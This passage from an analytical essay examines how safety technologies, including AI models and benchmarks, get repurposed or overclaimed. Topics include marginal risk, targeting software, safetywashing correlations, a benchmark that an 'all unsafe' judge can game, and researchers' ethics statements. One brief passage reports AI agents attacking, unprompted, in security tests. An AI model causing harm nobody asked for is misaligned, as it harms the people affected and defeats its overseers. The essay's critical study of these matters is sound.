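The tool added five break-ins on balance, but the developer could claim to have prevented 100, and a critic could blame the tool for 60. Subtracting 60 from 100 would wrongly suggest that the tool prevented 40 break-ins on balance.

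Developers usually count only the harm prevented. They chose the intended use, test for it, and hear from customers when it works, while reuse happens later and elsewhere. Good intentions also make people less watchful. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers at North American universities for *That's important, but*. Several assumed that a beneficial purpose would reduce or eliminate harmful consequences. One professor, whose research aims to mitigate an existing problem, said "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences".

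Companies have a further reason not to look for misuse they cannot prevent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a company has an incentive to test whether its model gives out dangerous information, because it can fix the model if it does. But if the company finds a misuse it cannot prevent, it has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that people can use for attacks.

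Critics often leave out the counterfactual because they can identify victims of misuse but can only guess which attacks would have happened anyway. Many are also more interested in blame than in the total amount of harm. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells a gun to a murderer is partly responsible for the death, even if the shop next door would have sold him one. That is a good reason to condemn the sale, but it does not show that the sale increased the number of murders.

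Narayanan and Kapoor recommend estimating marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other technology. In 2024 they and their collaborators judged that openly released models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk from sexual images made of people without their consent. Such estimates go out of date quickly. Two years later, teams used models to find the PHP flaws, although those models were closed.

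A tool can also be unfair even if it does more good than harm. Around Corbett, the cameras helped conservationists and tigers, but much of the harm fell on the women who gathered firewood.

### Fewer deaths per strike and more deaths in total

A tool can make each use less harmful and still increase total harm, because people may use it more. In a hypothetical war:

- Before the army gets targeting software: 100 strikes × 5 deaths = 500 deaths.
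- Afterwards: 400 strikes × 2 deaths = 800 deaths.

Suppose an army reduces deaths per strike from five to two but increases its strikes from 100 to 400. Deaths per strike fall by 60 percent, but total deaths rise by 60 percent, from 500 to 800. The army could truthfully say that its strikes had become much more precise. At two deaths per strike, total deaths would exceed the old figure if the army made more than 250 strikes.

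Whether the software increased deaths depends on how many strikes the army would have made without it, which this comparison assumes is 100. If the army would have made 400 anyway, at five deaths each, 2,000 people would have died, so the software saved 1,200 lives. The break-even point is 160 strikes, since 160 × 5 = 800, the number of deaths with the software.

A rise in strikes after the software arrives is weak evidence that the software caused it. In Somalia, for example, the US president had loosened the rules shortly before Maven came into use. A staggered introduction, in which some units get the software months before similar units in the same war, would give much better evidence. Suppose strikes rise from 100 to 400 in the units with the software and from 100 to 300 in those without it. About 300 of the 400 strikes would then have happened anyway, and the software led to about 100.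 If the 400 strikes killed 800 people, and the 300 strikes without the software would have killed 1,500, the software saved about 700 lives even though it led to more strikes.

Documents could show how the software caused the increase. Investigators could look for strikes that commanders had rejected because they expected too many deaths, and for similar strikes that they approved once the software predicted fewer. They could also find out what had limited the number of strikes before. Faster target recognition changes little for an army that already has more vetted targets than aircraft, but it can matter a great deal to one running out of targets, as Israel's was within days in October 2023. If strikes fell whenever the system was down and nothing else had changed, that would also be evidence of its effect. Armies keep most of these records secret, so outsiders can seldom say confidently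 whether the software caused the increase.

### Neutral tools and responsible users

Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools", but they conclude that developers should think harder about misuse. People who build risky tools often use the same claim of neutrality to argue that the users are responsible instead.

The argument fails because design affects how often people misuse a tool. Flock's customers can add immigration enforcement to their cameras by choosing an item in a menu. If they had to type in thousands of plates by hand, fewer would probably bother. Apple's nudity warning is also a detection system, but it sends no results to Apple, so the police cannot obtain them from the company.

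Intent is not a good measure of harm either. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use as the malicious reuse of work that was developed without harmful intent. This definition helps assign blame, but it could leave out cases like the Delhi rally, where the police may have meant well. Some developers also know who their users will be. One of Do and colleagues' interviewees had worked on a computer vision project that made spying easier for the US National Security Agency. He accepted this because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

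Security researchers have a better defence of dual-use tools. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), they have overwhelmingly supported developing such tools, because the functions that criminals misuse also protect dissidents, journalists and victims. They add that people have to study the tools to understand the harms. This defence weighs the benefits against the harms instead of denying responsibility for the harms, so evidence about a particular tool could prove the defence wrong.

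### Safety as a property of the deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious page or attachment. The email itself is ordinary, and the model that writes it is not given the page or attachment, so it could not reliably refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write any emails.

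Disinformation raises the same problem. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading social media posts had about 50 times the effect of false ones. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could summarise news stories for somebody who added misleading context afterwards. They would therefore put most defences outside the model, such as email scanners, blocklists of malicious sites and staff who review suspicious accounts. A reviewer can look at hundreds of requests from one account, while a model usually has to judge each request separately.

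The exceptions include child abuse images, which are harmful no matter who asks for them. The essay originally listed sexual images made without consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person pictured consented. Narayanan and Kapoor still think it is worthwhile for a model to refuse all nudes, because refusing harmless requests for nudes does much less harm than refusing harmless requests for emails.

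Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not call work on models useless.

Many cases of repurposing support their view. A more accurate version of Gaggle's software, for instance, would not have kept the Tennessee girl out of jail if it still flagged her joke, because state law required the alert to go to the police. But the argument is weaker for AI agents than it was for the chatbots of early 2024. An agent that can browse the web may be able to open the page behind the link and get some of the missing context, although a careful attacker can still split the job into innocent-looking pieces.

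Agents also cause harm that no user asked for, as in the two security tests of July 2026. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the UK AI Security Institute replayed its test, so the choice of model probably mattered. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that their claim applied mainly to misuse and less strongly to other failures.

### Developing protective technology first

Some technologies make others less dangerous, so the order in which they arrive can matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea, called differential technology development, in his book *Superintelligence*. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) credits him and proposes that public research funders, regulators, philanthropists and companies change the relative timing of technologies so that those that reduce risk come earlier. The paper's model is climate policy, which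 favours low-emission technology as a substitute for more harmful kinds. It considers the approach especially promising for synthetic biology and AI.

The idea has an ancient precedent. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in Warring States China who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence.

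Changing the order of research is more practical than banning it. Kaffee and colleagues summarise the objections to bans from a 2009 paper by Marchant and Pope: countries cannot enforce them on one another, the laws go out of date, and nobody can predict which discoveries will prove harmful. A funder can start protective work without anyone else's agreement, which avoids the enforcement problem. HAWK shows the value of good timing, because the attack on the scheme came before anyone had deployed it.

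Funders still have the problem of predicting which technologies will be protective. Urbina and colleagues' toxicity predictor would have seemed an obvious choice. A rough test is whether a technology protects people by identifying what is dangerous or vulnerable. Better ventilation reduces infections without identifying any pathogens, so it gives an attacker no useful information. Toxicity models, flaw finders and lists of hospitals can protect people only by identifying such things, and anyone with access gets the same information. Funders could reasonably support technologies like ventilation first and put stricter conditions on the others.

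*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they may still be worth using on balance. It proposes looking for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over what a model does. Looking for them is worthwhile but may not yield much, because businesses and ordinary users want that same control.

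### The safety label

The last argument is that calling a project "safety" work can make it acceptable to funders, customers or the public whatever its effects. Weizman makes a broader version of this argument when he claims that the laws of war authorise violence as well as limit it. The best-known work on the subject in AI is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), whose title refers to presenting improvements in general ability as progress in safety.

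To test how easily this could happen, the researchers combined 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and reading tests, into a capability score, weighting them to best capture the differences between models. The score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among 26 chat models. They then compared each model's rank on this score with its rank on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that both put the models in the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

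| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

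For comparison, the ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability or to the computing power used in training. A company could therefore raise its scores on them by building a bigger model, then advertise the result as safety work. Ren and colleagues also give BBQ, a test of social bias, as an example of a misused benchmark. BBQ includes some questions with clear answers only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones that reveal bias. Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a safety measure, even though those results correlated with general ability at 0.77.

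An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. A more capable model may give fewer false answers, which benefits its users. But the company would have made that improvement anyway, and the weapons result shows that the same model may also have become more dangerous.

Those figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, but two studies from 2026 support part of the argument. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. They also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently, so whether a model counts as "less biased" may depend on which test the company chose.

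Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records the model finds with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a fraction p of the records is unsafe, a model that calls every record unsafe scores

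2p ÷ (1 + p)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a judge that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The link with capability also depended on the scoring, as scores on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.71 with average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with accuracy on the safe records alone.

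These studies show that a developer can easily earn a safety label, but not that the label has led anybody to accept a harmful project. Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons the label might spread: companies want good publicity, scientists want grants, and people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research. All three are plausible, but the benchmark correlations do not test them. A direct test would give funders or reviewers the same proposal with and without the word "safety" and compare their decisions.

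### How far researchers consider misuse

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, required every paper to discuss its effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements. About 10 percent of the papers effectively opted out, for instance by calling the requirement "not applicable". The average statement was 169 words long. It contained 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative", though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. The word "malicious" appeared 113 times, so at least 94 percent of the statements did not contain it, though some may have described misuse in other terms.

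Some authors took the task seriously. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, and discussed misuse in detail. But NeurIPS set no standard of quality, and in a separate survey just under half of the authors said they had spent less than an hour on their statements. The conference replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021.

Interviews and surveys show a similar gap between concern and action. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers. All of them thought researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work cause some, but none looked for them proactively. Some relied on university ethics boards, which examine risks to study participants, not to society. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed 48 people who work on language technology. Of these, 77 percent called dual use important to their research and 46 percent thought about it often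 or always, but 32 percent took no steps to prevent misuse. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the true gap may be wider.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, which 4,260 AI researchers completed in mid-2024. When asked for the one thing that worried them most, they most often named malicious use (10.6 percent) and other misuse (9.9 percent). Yet 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The questions were about AI in general, and a researcher can worry about AI while considering their own project harmless.

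The checklist's questions are sensible. A recent version covers harm from a technology that works correctly, from one that gives wrong results, and from misuse. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which proposes a safety training method for reasoning models, names dual use, excessive refusals and a false sense of security as possible harms. One good answer doesn't show how common good answers are. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that researchers in that field underused such statements and often wrote ineffective ones. It blames checklists like the NeurIPS one for making ethics look like bureaucracy. The example of the professor who saw no reason to worry suggests that a protective aim could make researchers less careful, so somebody should compare the answers in safety papers with those in other papers.

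### Failures without a denominator

A list of repurposed safety tools, however long, cannot show what share of safety tools are repurposed. Thirty known cases would be 30 percent of 100 tools but only 0.1 percent of 30,000. Journalists look for failures and rarely cover tools that work as intended, but some misuse stays secret, so the true rate could be higher or lower than a list of cases suggests.

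To calculate a rate, researchers have to choose a group before they know what happened to its members. Sandbrook and colleagues came close with their camera-trap survey, which asked scientists about their latest project instead of their worst one. About 44 percent had used pictures of people doing something illegal. This is a rate, but it includes enforcement that many would consider legitimate.

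*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023) did something similar with documents, tracing three decades of computer vision research into later patents. When an institution, country or subfield had papers that led to patents, most of those papers led to surveillance patents. The number of papers that did so grew more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. A version published in *Nature* in 2025 covered more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, according to Nature Asia (2025). The study gives proportions as well as counts, but it does not measure harm, because companies never build many of the things they patent. Most of the papers were also not safety research.

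The same approach would work for safety tools. A researcher could list every facial recognition system that police forces in one country bought in a given year to find missing people, then check five years later what the police had used each one for. The study would give systems that nobody had repurposed the same weight as those that made headlines.

### Questions to answer before claiming a reduction

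Before release, a developer can only estimate the harm from reuse, because that harm depends on what other people will do. The developer can still answer four questions, and should do so before claiming that the tool reduces harm.

- Which part could somebody reuse? The developer can try it out by reversing a score, replacing a list, sending the alerts to a different person or reading the records as an attacker would. Each takes an afternoon and needs no real victim.
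- Who could reuse it? The answer should include the owner and its partners as well as thieves. The Delhi police, the forest staff at Corbett and the outside police forces that searched Texas school cameras all had authorised access, so better encryption would have stopped none of them.
- What would it cost them, compared with their next best option? Undoing the data filtering in a protein model cost at most about $80 in computing time. A low price matters most when the alternative is expensive, as it was for the plant poachers who replaced dozens of field trips with online records. It matters much less when attackers already have something equally good.
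- Who can stop it, and would they want to? Google could not enforce its limit on military use after leaving Project Maven. An independent auditor who can read the logs and suspend a user's access offers much better protection. If the only body able to stop the reuse is the one that benefits from it, the developer should expect the reuse to continue and include it in the estimate.
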